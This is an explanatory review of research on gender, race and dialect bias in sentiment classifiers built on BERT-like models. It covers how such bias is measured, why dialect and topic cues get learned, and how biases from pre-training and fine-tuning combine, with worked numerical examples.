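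Measuring author bias requires texts by people whose group is known, so that the error rates described above can be compared between groups. A gap between women and men may arise only because they review different products, and reviews of some products are harder to classify. A careful test would compare authors within the same product category.

A classifier that shows no bias on one of these tests may still have biases that the test can't detect. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that a system could show no bias on their sentences and still cause harm.

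### Rewording the sentences

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on about 1,200 tweets. They reworded seven of the Equity Evaluation Corpus's templates in 40 ways that kept the meaning, for example by changing "The conversation with [person]" to "My interaction with [person]". Thirteen of the rewordings changed the bias result. A significant bias in favour of men disappeared in nine, such a bias appeared in three, and the direction of the bias reversed in one.

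The direction of the gap was fairly stable, since 28 of the 40 rewordings still favoured men and only one favoured women. The rewordings mostly affected whether the gap was statistically significant, which a slight change in its size can decide. Even so, a developer who tried only one or two templates could easily have concluded that the classifier was unbiased.

Group error measures can shift as well. For a classifier of toxic comments, Seshadri and colleagues summed the absolute differences between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate. Rewording reduced this total from 7.69 to 5.78 but raised the equivalent total for false negatives from 1.22 to 2.77. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings from a wider set of models.

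*BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) compared sets of test sentences on 14 publicly available sentiment models. It counted a failure when swapping the demographic group mentioned in a sentence changed the score by more than 0.2. For gender, the models failed 4.7% of the cases in the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 13.4% of those in CrowS-Pairs, a collection of stereotyped sentences written by crowd workers. The test sets gave different failure rates but broadly similar rankings of the models by bias, so they are more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often a model will go wrong in use.

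Some swaps also fail as comparisons. When Kardkovács and colleagues had a language model generate test sentences, the model turned a Sunday school teacher with a Bible into a "Friday school" teacher with a Quran. A change in score might then reflect the odd phrase as much as the religion.

A more general objection is that models react to any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical questions and found that the chatbot model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender unchanged, the model changed 14.1%. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

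One proposal is to compare every swap with a paraphrase that alters about as much of the text. Some bias remains under this comparison. In a test on biographies of professors and nurses, making the subject female lowered a model's log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of that answer's probability to the other's) by about 0.5, but it changed the model's decision only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Random reactions to wording tend to cancel in a signed average, so they affect the mean gap less than the mean absolute gap or a count of changed labels. The paraphrase standard may be too strict, because a paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly and make the model look more sensitive to wording than it is.

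### Training the classifier again

A number called the seed sets the head's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Changing the seed produces a slightly different classifier from the same base model and data.

The random seed used in training can change a model's measured bias considerably while hardly affecting its accuracy. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), researchers trained the BERT-like model DeBERTa-L to detect toxic text with several seeds. Its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but its equalized-odds gap, which reflects differences between groups in true and false positive rates, ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A developer who trained it only once could have ended up with one of the fairest models in the comparison or one of the least fair.

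Ordinary error bars don't reveal this problem, because they usually account only for the random choice of test examples. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech model, identical except for the random seed. For Black speakers, the group for whom the model performed worst, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the interval calculated from a single run. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes earlier work in which fairness also varied significantly across 25 copies of BERT, each pre-trained from scratch with a different seed.

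Averaging several training runs reduces the effect of the random seed on bias scores. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which studies cognitive rather than demographic biases, found that scores varied between seeds but their averages recovered a stable pattern. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues train each sentiment model five times and take a majority vote, which reduces the influence of chance but no longer shows how far the five runs disagreed. If a study compares two base models after a single run of each, any difference it finds may be due to the seeds rather than the models.

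### Tests on the base model

It would be convenient to measure bias in the base model and predict the classifier's bias from that. A common measure of this kind is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which works on the lists of numbers that represent words. The association of a word w with careers rather than family is

s(w) = average similarity of w to career words − average similarity of w to family words

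WEAT compares this value for male words, such as "brother", with its value for female words, such as "sister".

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether intrinsic bias scores predict behaviour on a task. They raised and lowered the bias in word representations, then trained hundreds of systems on them, some to detect hate speech and others to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. The correlation was moderately positive for pronouns with one type of word representation, absent in most other conditions, and negative in a few. They used older representations similar to GloVe and kept them frozen during training, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a fine-tuned BERT. They also didn't study sentiment.

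Later work suggests that part of the disagreement comes from mismatched tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the task's own test. The correlation becomes moderate to high for pronouns but stays weak or absent for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a base-model measure that had correlated strongly with task bias lost almost all correlation (r² = 0.025) when computed on a different dataset from the task's. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), some base-model measures correlated strongly with bias in occupation classification, while others, including CrowS-Pairs, correlated less strongly. That comparison covered only five models, too few for a precise estimate.

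*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its literature review that base-model tests can also disagree with one another. A better score on one of them may also leave behaviour on a task unchanged. This complicates any test of the bias transfer hypothesis, because a weak correlation between base-model scores and bias after fine-tuning could mean either that fine-tuning overwrites pre-training bias or that the base-model test measured an association that doesn't affect the model's behaviour on the task.

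### Other cues and formats

In most tests, researchers signal a group in only one way, such as with a name, and treat the result as the model's bias towards that group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested four signals of the user's race: first names, African American English, earlier conversations and explicit labels. The researchers used 14.8 million prompts to ask three chatbot models for medical, salary or legal advice.

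In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced clearly opposite results about which race the model favoured. A test with only one cue would have contradicted the majority result 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect differed from the other cues most often.

Tonneau and colleagues found that OLMo 2 never guessed that a writer of African American English was Black, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than those of the other two models they tested. It apparently responded to the wording without identifying a group. A sentiment classifier could have the same kind of author bias, and a test with names would then miss it. This is only a possibility, because the study tested prompted chatbots and did not measure sentiment.

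The measured bias can also depend on the format of the answer. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) trained speech models to avoid stereotyped answers on a multiple-choice test. The improvement carried over only partly to a second multiple-choice test and inconsistently to longer answers such as career advice. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) likewise reports failures that appear only when a model writes freely.

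That matters less for a sentiment classifier, which outputs a label or score both in testing and in use. The larger mismatch is in the length of the input. Sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus average about seven words, while a film review can run to several paragraphs and refer to a female character in each. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that the gaps they measured come from changing a single word, and that several gendered words in a longer text may have a bigger effect.

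## When does a classifier learn to use an author's writing style?

Clues about who wrote a text help a classifier only when the wording leaves the sentiment unclear. Many texts are ambiguous in this way, and for those, a stylistic habit that correlates with the label in the training data improves the classifier's guesses. The most direct measurements of this effect come from tweets, because researchers could set the strength of the correlation themselves.

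### Why training gives weight to style

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of positive and negative tweets. African American English (AAE) accounts for 70% of the positive tweets and 30% of the negative ones, and the rest are in standard English. Going by the dialect alone, an AAE tweet has a 0.70 chance of being positive, and a standard English tweet has a 0.30 chance.

A classifier's input also includes words that express a mood. If these words are independent of dialect within each label, the evidence from mood words and the evidence from dialect add up on the log-odds scale. Dialect raises the log-odds for an AAE tweet by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and lowers them for a standard English tweet by the same amount.

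| Chance of "positive" from the mood words alone | Same words in AAE | Same words in standard English |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Dialect decides the label in the three middle rows but hardly matters in the top and bottom ones. Most of the benefit of using dialect in training also comes from ambiguous tweets. It cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.61 on tweets in the 0.50 row, but only from 0.20 to 0.18 on those in the 0.95 row.

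Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked their sentiment classifier's mistakes by hand and found that many of the misclassified tweets were ambiguous. For example, the classifier labelled "I can't take Amanda seriously" as negative, although the tweet's author had added a positive emoji.

Style also has the advantage of being frequent. A word like "awful" is strong evidence, but most tweets don't contain it, and training adjusts a word's weight only on examples where the word appears. Spelling and grammar are present in nearly every tweet, so the classifier has far more examples of them to learn from.

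A cue that is easy to recognise can also dominate early in training. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) inverted 20% of the images in one class and 80% of those in the other, a change that is easy for a classifier to detect. Their classifiers soon did well on images that fitted this pattern and very badly on the rest, where accuracy improved only gradually. They attribute this to inversion being the fastest way to reduce the loss at first, then becoming less useful once the classifiers had learned to recognise the objects. When they swapped the roles, so that inversion was the class to predict and the harder-to-recognise objects were the cue, the early reliance on the cue disappeared.

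A classifier can keep relying on a poor cue even after it has learned better ones. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) studied a classifier of land birds and water birds trained on photographs in which the background usually matched the bird. The classifier was right only 68.8% of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background. Retraining only the last layer on data without that correlation raised this to 91.1%. So the network had already learned what the birds looked like, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. The researchers drew the same conclusion from two text tasks with BERT, one of which was detecting toxic comments.

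### How the tweets got their labels

The tweet experiments need two labels for each tweet, one for the author's dialect and one for the sentiment. The dialect labels come from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They took 59.2 million tweets that American users sent in 2013 with their location attached, and looked up the racial make-up of each neighbourhood in the census. A statistical model then learned which words were typical of which neighbourhoods. It could assign a tweet from a largely Black neighbourhood to another category if the wording didn't fit.

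This label describes language more than race. Blodgett and colleagues stress that not all African Americans speak AAE and that not all AAE speakers are African American. But the model's African American category did match the dialect that linguists describe. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were more typical of that category. The construction in "I be tripping" was about 12 times as common in tweets by users the model placed in that category as in tweets by users it placed in the white category.

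Elazar and Goldberg added sentiment labels based on emoji. They kept only tweets whose dialect label had a confidence above 80%. This makes the dialect unusually easy to recognise, so they describe the data as an extreme case.

### Changing the mix of dialects

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used these tweets to vary the correlation between dialect and sentiment. Every version of the dataset had equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, and equal numbers in AAE and standard English, but the share of each dialect within each sentiment varied. For example, when AAE made up 70% of the positive tweets, it made up 30% of the negative ones.

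Their classifier used features from DeepMoji, a 2017 model trained to predict emoji on more than a billion tweets. They measured the gap between the dialects in true positive rate, which can be calculated for negative tweets as well as positive ones.

| AAE share of positive tweets | Accuracy | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.38 |
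| 80% | 0.84 | 0.45 |

The gap grew with every step, as the log-odds calculation predicts. At a 60% share, dialect should determine the label of tweets whose mood words give them a 0.40 to 0.60 chance of being positive. At 80%, the range is 0.20 to 0.80, so dialect should determine many more labels.

The gap of 0.19 in the first row must have another source, because dialect and sentiment were uncorrelated in that version. It may come from DeepMoji's own training, or emoji may indicate mood less reliably in one of the dialects. The imbalance therefore explains only 0.26 of the 0.45 gap.

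A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the most biased of the four classifiers. The rise in accuracy suggests that the test tweets had the same skew as the training tweets. If they did, and if the gap was equally large for both sentiments, the last row implies that the classifier labeled about 93% of tweets correctly in the two common combinations (positive AAE and negative standard English) and 48% in the two rare ones. On a test with equal numbers of all four combinations, its accuracy would be about 0.7, below the 0.76 of the classifier trained on balanced data.

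Other researchers have since adopted this set-up as a benchmark. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) describes the usual version, with an 80% share in training and a balanced test set. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) varied the AAE share of positive tweets from 20% to 80%, including cases where AAE is associated with negative labels. The accuracy and fairness of a classifier trained in the standard way both varied greatly with this share.

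### What the classifier's features contain

Elazar and Goldberg instead asked whether a sentiment classifier's internal features reveal the author's dialect. They trained a small neural network on sentiment, then trained a second classifier, called an attacker, to guess the dialect from the network's features. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

With balanced training data, the attacker was right 64.5% of the time. With an 80% share, it was right 73.5% of the time, and the sentiment classifier's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 79.5%. The attacker was always trained and tested on balanced tweets, so it couldn't identify dialect from sentiment alone. A network trained directly to recognise dialect reached 83.9%. Sentiment training therefore preserved some information about dialect even when dialect was useless for the task, and more when it was useful.

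DeepMoji's features were even more revealing, with 84.7% for dialect. In the benchmark version of the tweet experiment, DeepMoji stays fixed and only the layers on top of it learn. Information about dialect is therefore available from the start, and the task data influence how much the classifier uses it.

A feature can reveal the dialect without affecting the sentiment score, so the true positive rate gap is better evidence of bias than successful recovery of the dialect.

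The effects were smaller for gender and age. When the task was to tell whether a tweet had mentioned another user, the attacker guessed gender correctly 60.1% of the time with balanced data and 64.0% with skewed data. For age, it was correct 59.4% and 59.7% of the time. These tweets came from only 436 people, so the attacker may have picked up some habits of individuals.

### From dialect to gender

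Reviews by women and men are much harder to tell apart than these two dialects, and a classifier should give a weak cue little weight even when the data is badly skewed. Suppose women wrote 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones, but a review's style indicates the right gender only 60% of the time, roughly as in the Trustpilot reviews with balanced topics. Then 56% of positive reviews look like women's (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), as do 44% of negative ones. Style determines the label only if the chance that the review is positive, judging by the rest of it, is between 0.44 and 0.56. If women wrote 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones, the range shrinks to 0.48–0.52.

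By this estimate, gendered style should influence review classifiers far less than dialect influenced the tweet classifiers. But the estimate assumes that gender is equally easy to infer from every review, and a few contain an obvious cue such as "my husband". It also leaves out topic, which can link gender to a label, as it did with the cream and the trimmer.

### The same experiment with names, pronouns and topics

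*CausaLM* (2020) describes a similar experiment on subject bias. The researchers expanded the Equity Evaluation Corpus to 33,738 longer and more varied sentences, each labelled with a mood. They made three versions, which differed in how strongly the mood correlated with the gender or race of the person described. For each version, they trained a classifier on BERT's features and swapped the person's gender or race in the test sentences.

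The effect of a swap was measured by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the moods. For example, if the probabilities of three moods change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.6.

| Version of the data | Gender: correlation | Gender: effect | Race: correlation | Race: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Gentle | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.069 | 0.027 |
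| Aggressive | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.242 | 0.345 |

From the gentle to the aggressive version, the correlation with race became about 3.5 times as strong, but the effect became about 13 times as large. The researchers list only one random seed, so the small differences between the balanced and gentle versions could be partly due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger jump in the last row.

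The true positive rate gap mostly did not reflect this bias. For gender it was 0.003 in both the balanced and the aggressive versions, and for race it reached only 0.049. This is probably because most of these sentences contain a plain emotion word, so a swap changed the classifier's confidence but not its answer. Many of the tweets had no such word, and the gap was large for the tweets.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with real reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen goods and films, using topic instead of gender or race. They deleted some reviews to raise the correlation between a topic and the sentiment label from 0.002 to 0.127. The estimated effect of a film-related topic on the classification of film reviews rose from 0.207 to 0.605. A classifier trained on reviews skewed this way got only 58% of reviews right in a balanced test. A fairly weak correlation can therefore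 seriously harm a classifier's performance if the cue is as easy to recognise as a topic.

### When predictions are more skewed than the data

A classifier can exaggerate a correlation as well as reproduce it. This exaggeration is called bias amplification, and it means the classifier's predictions differ between groups by more than the labels in the data do. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) traces the term to Zhao and colleagues' work on recognising situations in images.

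In a hypothetical set of 100 AAE tweets, 70 are positive. The classifier correctly labels the 60 clear tweets (42 positive, 18 negative). The other 40 are completely ambiguous, so it can use only the dialect and estimates a 0.70 chance that each is positive. Since 0.70 is more than half, it labels all 40 positive, for a total of 82 instead of 70. If the positive and negative figures are reversed for standard English, it labels 18 of 100 tweets positive instead of 30, so a 40-point difference in the data becomes a 64-point difference in the predictions.

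The probabilities in this example are accurate, since 28 of the 40 ambiguous tweets are positive. The amplification arises when the classifier turns each probability into a yes-or-no label. A firm that only wants to know the overall mood of its customers could avoid this kind of amplification by averaging the probabilities instead, which would give the correct 70%.

More accurate training wouldn't necessarily help. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) analyses a related case, in which a classifier predicts the more common class too often. It proves that even the best possible classifier does this when the features separate the classes poorly and the class frequencies are more informative.

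Hall and colleagues found that bias amplification depended heavily on whether the group or the class was easier to recognise. They blended two pictures into one, where the first picture determined the class and the second determined the group, and varied which was clearer. When the class picture was clearer, the predictions were less skewed than the data. As the group picture became clearer, amplification appeared and grew. In their other experiments, amplification was stronger early in training and in both very small and very large models. It also generally increased with the skew of the data until the skew was nearly total.

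These were image classifiers with artificial groups, but the pattern suggests where to expect amplification in text. In the tweets Elazar and Goldberg studied, the group (dialect) was easier to recognise than the class (sentiment), with accuracies of 83.9% and 67.4%. A review usually makes its verdict plain but reveals little about its author, so gender is probably harder to recognise than sentiment. A review classifier may therefore understate a gender difference in its training data on average.

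A classifier that doesn't amplify bias can still be biased. If it labels 70% of AAE tweets and 30% of other tweets positive because those were the proportions in its training data, its amplification is zero, but its individual decisions may still depend on dialect.

### Accuracy on women's and men's reviews

In *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, Thelwall (2018) trained sentiment classifiers on restaurant and hotel reviews, balanced by rating. He found that they were more accurate on women's reviews than on men's in every dataset, though he describes the biases as small.

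Unequal accuracy is different from unequal scores, as two invented classifiers illustrate. Each is tested on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews from each gender.

| | Positive reviews labelled correctly | Negative reviews labelled correctly | Accuracy | Share labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, women | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Classifier A, men | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
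| Classifier B, women | 90% | 80% | 85% | 55% |
| Classifier B, men | 80% | 90% | 85% | 45% |

Classifier A makes more mistakes about men but doesn't favour either group. Classifier B is equally accurate for both but tends to score women higher. A classifier that has learned to associate women's style with satisfaction would resemble B. Thelwall's finding is about a difference in accuracy, like A's.

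His result is weak evidence that classifiers use gendered style, because they would also be more accurate on women's reviews if women expressed their opinions more plainly.

Unequal accuracy can still distort a comparison between groups. Suppose 80% of women and 80% of men liked a hotel. Classifier A would label 74% of the women's reviews positive (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) but only 68% of the men's. Its mistakes move both figures towards 50%, and it makes more mistakes on men's reviews. The hotel would see a six-point difference in satisfaction that doesn't exist. Thelwall likewise warns that sentiment analysis of mixed data gives too much weight to women's opinions, and suggests correcting for this when necessary.

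He also found that training on one gender's reviews improved performance less than adding more reviews from both genders, so he sees no need for separate classifiers unless a developer has more data than the system can handle. This suggests that women and men don't express opinions in very different ways, which fits the evidence that gendered style is a weak signal.

### Dialect in newer models

The tweet experiments used models from 2018 or earlier. Recent studies have tested how newer models respond to dialect, but didn't vary the mix of dialects and labels in the training data. They provide evidence that newer models are still sensitive to dialect, but weaker evidence of how strongly a given imbalance in that mix would affect them.

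*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a chatbot's answers and help to train it. The models' accuracy in matching human preferences was on average 4% lower on texts in African American Language (the paper's term for the dialect) than on texts in White mainstream English. They also often scored the African American Language version of a text lower than the White mainstream English version. The researchers point to preference data from unrepresentative groups of people as one way such biases can arise. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that writing a chatbot's instructions in dialect could make its answers more negative in tone, especially about politics and religion.

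Further fine-tuning can reduce the sensitivity to dialect, but not reliably. *Side-by-side comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) measured which stereotyped traits language models associated with each tweet in pairs that had the same intent but were written in the two dialects. Fine-tuning the models to treat both versions alike reduced the average difference between dialects for some traits when the models judged one tweet at a time. The improvement was not consistent across traits when the models were given both tweets together.

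## How do task-data bias and pre-training bias combine?

How the two biases combine depends largely on whether they involve the same cue. If pre-training and the task data give weight to different cues, the fine-tuned classifier can use both. If they give different weights to the same cue, fine-tuning moves the weight from its pre-trained value towards the one that best fits the task data. Both claims follow from simple linear models and hold only partly in real networks.

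### Two different cues

A cue learned in pre-training can survive fine-tuning because a linear model's weight on a feature changes only when a training example contains that feature. If no review in the task data contains the cue, its weight does not change.

*Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves that fine-tuning a linear model by gradient descent on squared error does not change its weights on features absent from the fine-tuning data. Its example is an image classifier that recognises cigarette lighters partly by the flame. If a developer deletes every picture with a flame and fine-tunes the classifier on the rest, the remaining pictures cannot change the weight on flames. Similarly, fine-tuning a linear model on reviews that contain no first names would leave its weights on first names unchanged.

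Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LEVI*, combine this result with an older finding that ordinary training gives weight to a spurious feature if the feature helps predict the label in the training data. Fine-tuning therefore adds weight to the task data's own spurious features and doesn't change the weight of those that never vary in the task data. They imagine a classifier of duck pictures whose base model uses the background and whose task data contain mostly white ducks. After fine-tuning, both the background and the colour influence its answers.

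They also give a numerical example with five features, two of them spurious. The label should depend only on the three useful ones.

| | Old spurious cue | Useful A | Useful B | Useful C | New spurious cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained from scratch on the task data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model after fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

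The first two features are zero in all three task examples, so fine-tuning leaves their weights at 1. The other three features vary, and fitting all three examples exactly requires a weight of 1 on each. The fine-tuned model therefore uses both spurious cues, but it is also the only one of the three trained models that uses all the useful features.

Roh and colleagues then test the models on four cases in which the spurious cues are unrelated to the label. The fine-tuned model is off by 2 every time, while the other two are off by 1 on average. This result depends on the choice of cases, because the two spurious cues have the same sign in all four and their effects add up. If the cues had opposite signs, their effects would cancel and the fine-tuned model would get every answer exactly right. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of case, all three models would have an average error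 of 1.

Two biases can be present without widening the gap between groups. Suppose a base model's associations lower the score of any review that mentions "my husband", and the task data teach the classifier to raise the score for "so" before an adjective. If women use both phrases more often than men, the average scores of women and men might be about equal. Reviews with only one of the phrases would still get the wrong score.

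Roh and colleagues restrict their argument to spurious features that don't overlap between pre-training and fine-tuning. This seriously limits how well the argument applies to demographic bias, because words like "she" are common in both general text and film reviews.

### Does an unused cue survive in a real network?

Each feature has its own weight in a linear model, but features share weights in a neural network, so training on pictures without flames can still change how the network responds to a flame. Experiments by Xue and colleagues show that old cues often survive, though less reliably than the proof would suggest.

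In one experiment, researchers trained a small image network to separate tigers and tulips from leopards and tractors, then fine-tuned it on tigers and leopards only. After 400 passes through the new data, it still put about 80% of tulips in the right class, compared with 50% for guessing. In another version, the researchers pasted half a tulip over some of the tigers and some of the leopards, so that tulips appeared equally in both classes. Accuracy on tulips fell to the level of guessing, while accuracy on tractors, which the new data still lacked, stayed fairly high. Fine-tuning removed the old association only when the new data showed the cue with both labels.

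They also fine-tuned the whole of a larger network, which had learned to associate flames with lighters and collars with Rhodesian ridgebacks, a dog breed. They used pictures chosen to leave out the flame or collar. The table gives the share of lighters and ridgebacks that the network recognised.

| | With the cue | Without the cue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighters, before fine-tuning | 76.9% | 13.9% | 63.0 points |
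| Lighters, after | 43.6% | 26.4% | 17.2 points |
| Ridgebacks, before | 70.2% | 27.4% | 42.8 points |
| Ridgebacks, after | 66.8% | 23.5% | 43.3 points |

The result for the collar matched the linear model's prediction, but the result for the flame did not. The gap for lighters shrank by almost three quarters, mainly because the network got worse at recognising lighters with flames. Software chose which pictures to remove, so a few flames may have remained in the data, but shared weights could also explain the change. Nobody could have predicted from the proof which of the two cues would persist.

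In one test, they took a collection of online comments and removed the harmless ones that mentioned Black people, so that every remaining comment mentioning them was toxic. A BERT model trained on this collection correctly labelled 97.2% of the toxic comments about Black people but only 17.3% of the harmless ones. Retraining its last layer on data with the same gap hardly helped, raising accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 17.9% to 21.8%. When they blended the features of comments about Black people into both toxic and harmless examples, it rose to 62.8%.

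In this test, the bias came from an earlier round of training on the same kind of comments, not from general text. The test is still good evidence that further training won't correct an association if nothing in the new data contradicts it.

Roh and colleagues tested the two-cue case in a small neural network. One spurious cue predicted the label during pre-training, and another did so during fine-tuning. On test data where neither cue predicted the label, the fine-tuned network was 68.9% accurate, compared with 69.5% for a network trained only on the fine-tuning data. The cue inherited from pre-training therefore did little net harm, perhaps because pre-training also taught the network something useful.

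### One shared cue

When both stages involve the same cue, its final weight is a compromise. The following illustration assumes a linear model with independent features, each measured as a deviation from its average, and gradient descent on half the squared error. Let w₀ be the cue's weight after pre-training, w\* the weight that best fits the task data, η the step size, and v the cue's variance in the task data. For this one cue, the slope of the loss is v(w − w\*), so each step removes a fraction ηv of the remaining distance to w\*. After t steps, the weight is

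w_t = w\* + (1 − ηv)^t (w₀ − w\*)

Suppose ηv = 0.01 and the task data favour a weight of 1. Three base models start with different weights on the cue.

| Weight after pre-training | After 40 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.99 |

If the cue doesn't vary in the task data, v is 0 and a weight of 0.5 stays at 0.5, as with the flames. Biases from different cues therefore add up, while the weight on a shared cue moves from its old value towards the new one.

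The formula is a weighted average of the pre-trained weight and the weight that fits the task data. After 100 steps, (1 − ηv)^t is about 0.37, so the pre-trained weight contributes 37% and the task-data weight 63%. After 500 steps, the pre-trained weight contributes less than 1%. With the same base model and the same reviews, pre-training can therefore look important or negligible depending on when the developer stops training. This may be one reason experiments comparing the two stages disagree.

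The bottom row shows how a classifier can look fair by accident. Its base model had the opposite association to the one in the task data, and the two cancel after about 40 steps. A developer who tested it then would find no bias from this cue, but another 60 steps would produce a clear bias.

If the task data contain the cue but don't link it to the label, w\* is 0, and fine-tuning gradually erases the old weight. A weight that starts at 0.5 falls to about 0.18 after 100 steps. This matches what happened with the tulips once they appeared equally in both classes.

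### Groups that the task data rarely mention

The variance in the formula depends on how often the cue appears. For a cue that is either present or absent, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of reviews that contain it. With a step size of 0.04, a cue found in half the reviews gives ηv = 0.01, as in the table above. Rarer cues keep much more of their old weight:

| Share of reviews with the cue | Pre-trained share after 100 steps | Pre-trained share after 1,000 steps |
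|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 70% | 3% |
| 1% | 96% | 67% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

By this reasoning, fine-tuning on film reviews should quickly overwrite a base model's associations with "she", because the word is common in reviews. It should have much less effect on associations with a religion or with a minority's first names, which few reviews mention. A classifier could then get its gender bias mostly from the reviews and its religious bias mostly from general text. This prediction comes from a simplified model. The optimisers used to train real networks often take relatively larger steps for rare features, which would weaken the effect.

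Longer training also doesn't necessarily make a real classifier fairer, even if it removes old associations. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports on models fine-tuned on four image and text benchmarks. Two common ways to compensate for unequal class sizes are showing the model more examples of the smaller class and counting those examples more heavily in the loss. Both could make accuracy on the worst-served group fall as training went on, until it was no better than without compensation. In terms of the formula, longer training brings the weight closer to w\*, which is no improvement if w\* is itself biased.

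### What a new classification head inherits

The formula treats the base model as if it already had a weight linking the cue to sentiment. But the new head starts with random weights, so this link doesn't exist yet. Pre-training bias has to come through the features the head receives.

Suppose one of the base model's features measures unpleasantness. The word "awful" raises it by 1, and a particular first name raises it by 0.2, because that name often appeared near unpleasant words in the pre-training text. Fine-tuning on reviews without first names trains the classification head to subtract 2 from the log-odds of "positive" for each unit of unpleasantness. This works well for "awful", but the head also subtracts 0.4 whenever the name appears. If the model would otherwise give an ambiguous review a 0.50 probability of being positive, mentioning the name lowers that probability to 0.40.

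In this example, the name's effect on the score is the 0.2 from pre-training times the 2 from fine-tuning, so it would be zero if either number were zero. The task data have no demographic bias, but they determine how much the base model's association affects the score. If the head learned to subtract 4 per unit instead of 2, the name's effect would double. The example is invented, and it assumes that fine-tuning doesn't change the feature itself.

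Task data can alter a model's representations as well as its head. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) compares the nearest neighbours of spurious words (the words with the most similar representations) before and after fine-tuning. The neighbours changed, which the paper interprets as the spurious words losing their original meaning. In this way, a neutral word's representation could become similar to those of negative words.

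### How easily the model can detect a cue

Pre-training can also strengthen task-data bias without adding any prejudice of its own. If a base model represents a cue clearly, fine-tuning can easily teach the model to use that cue in whatever way the task data suggest.

This idea helps explain why a language model can rely on a crude cue such as word overlap even when it has the information it needs. Researchers can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning on a task about whether one sentence implies another, BERT would label "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the words are the same. In the training data, 90% of pairs with such overlap had the label "entailment".

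Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities determine whether a fine-tuned model uses a spurious feature. The first is evidence that the feature is unreliable, which they measured as the share of training examples where it appears without the feature that determines the label. The second is extractability, or how easily a classifier can learn to detect a feature from the model's representations.

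The researchers measured extractability in bits. They trained a classifier to detect the feature from a growing set of examples, and at each stage calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the next batch of labels given the classifier's predictions. An easy feature soon needs very few bits. The relative extractability of the true feature is the total number of bits for the spurious feature divided by the total for the true one, so it is high when the true feature is the easier of the two.

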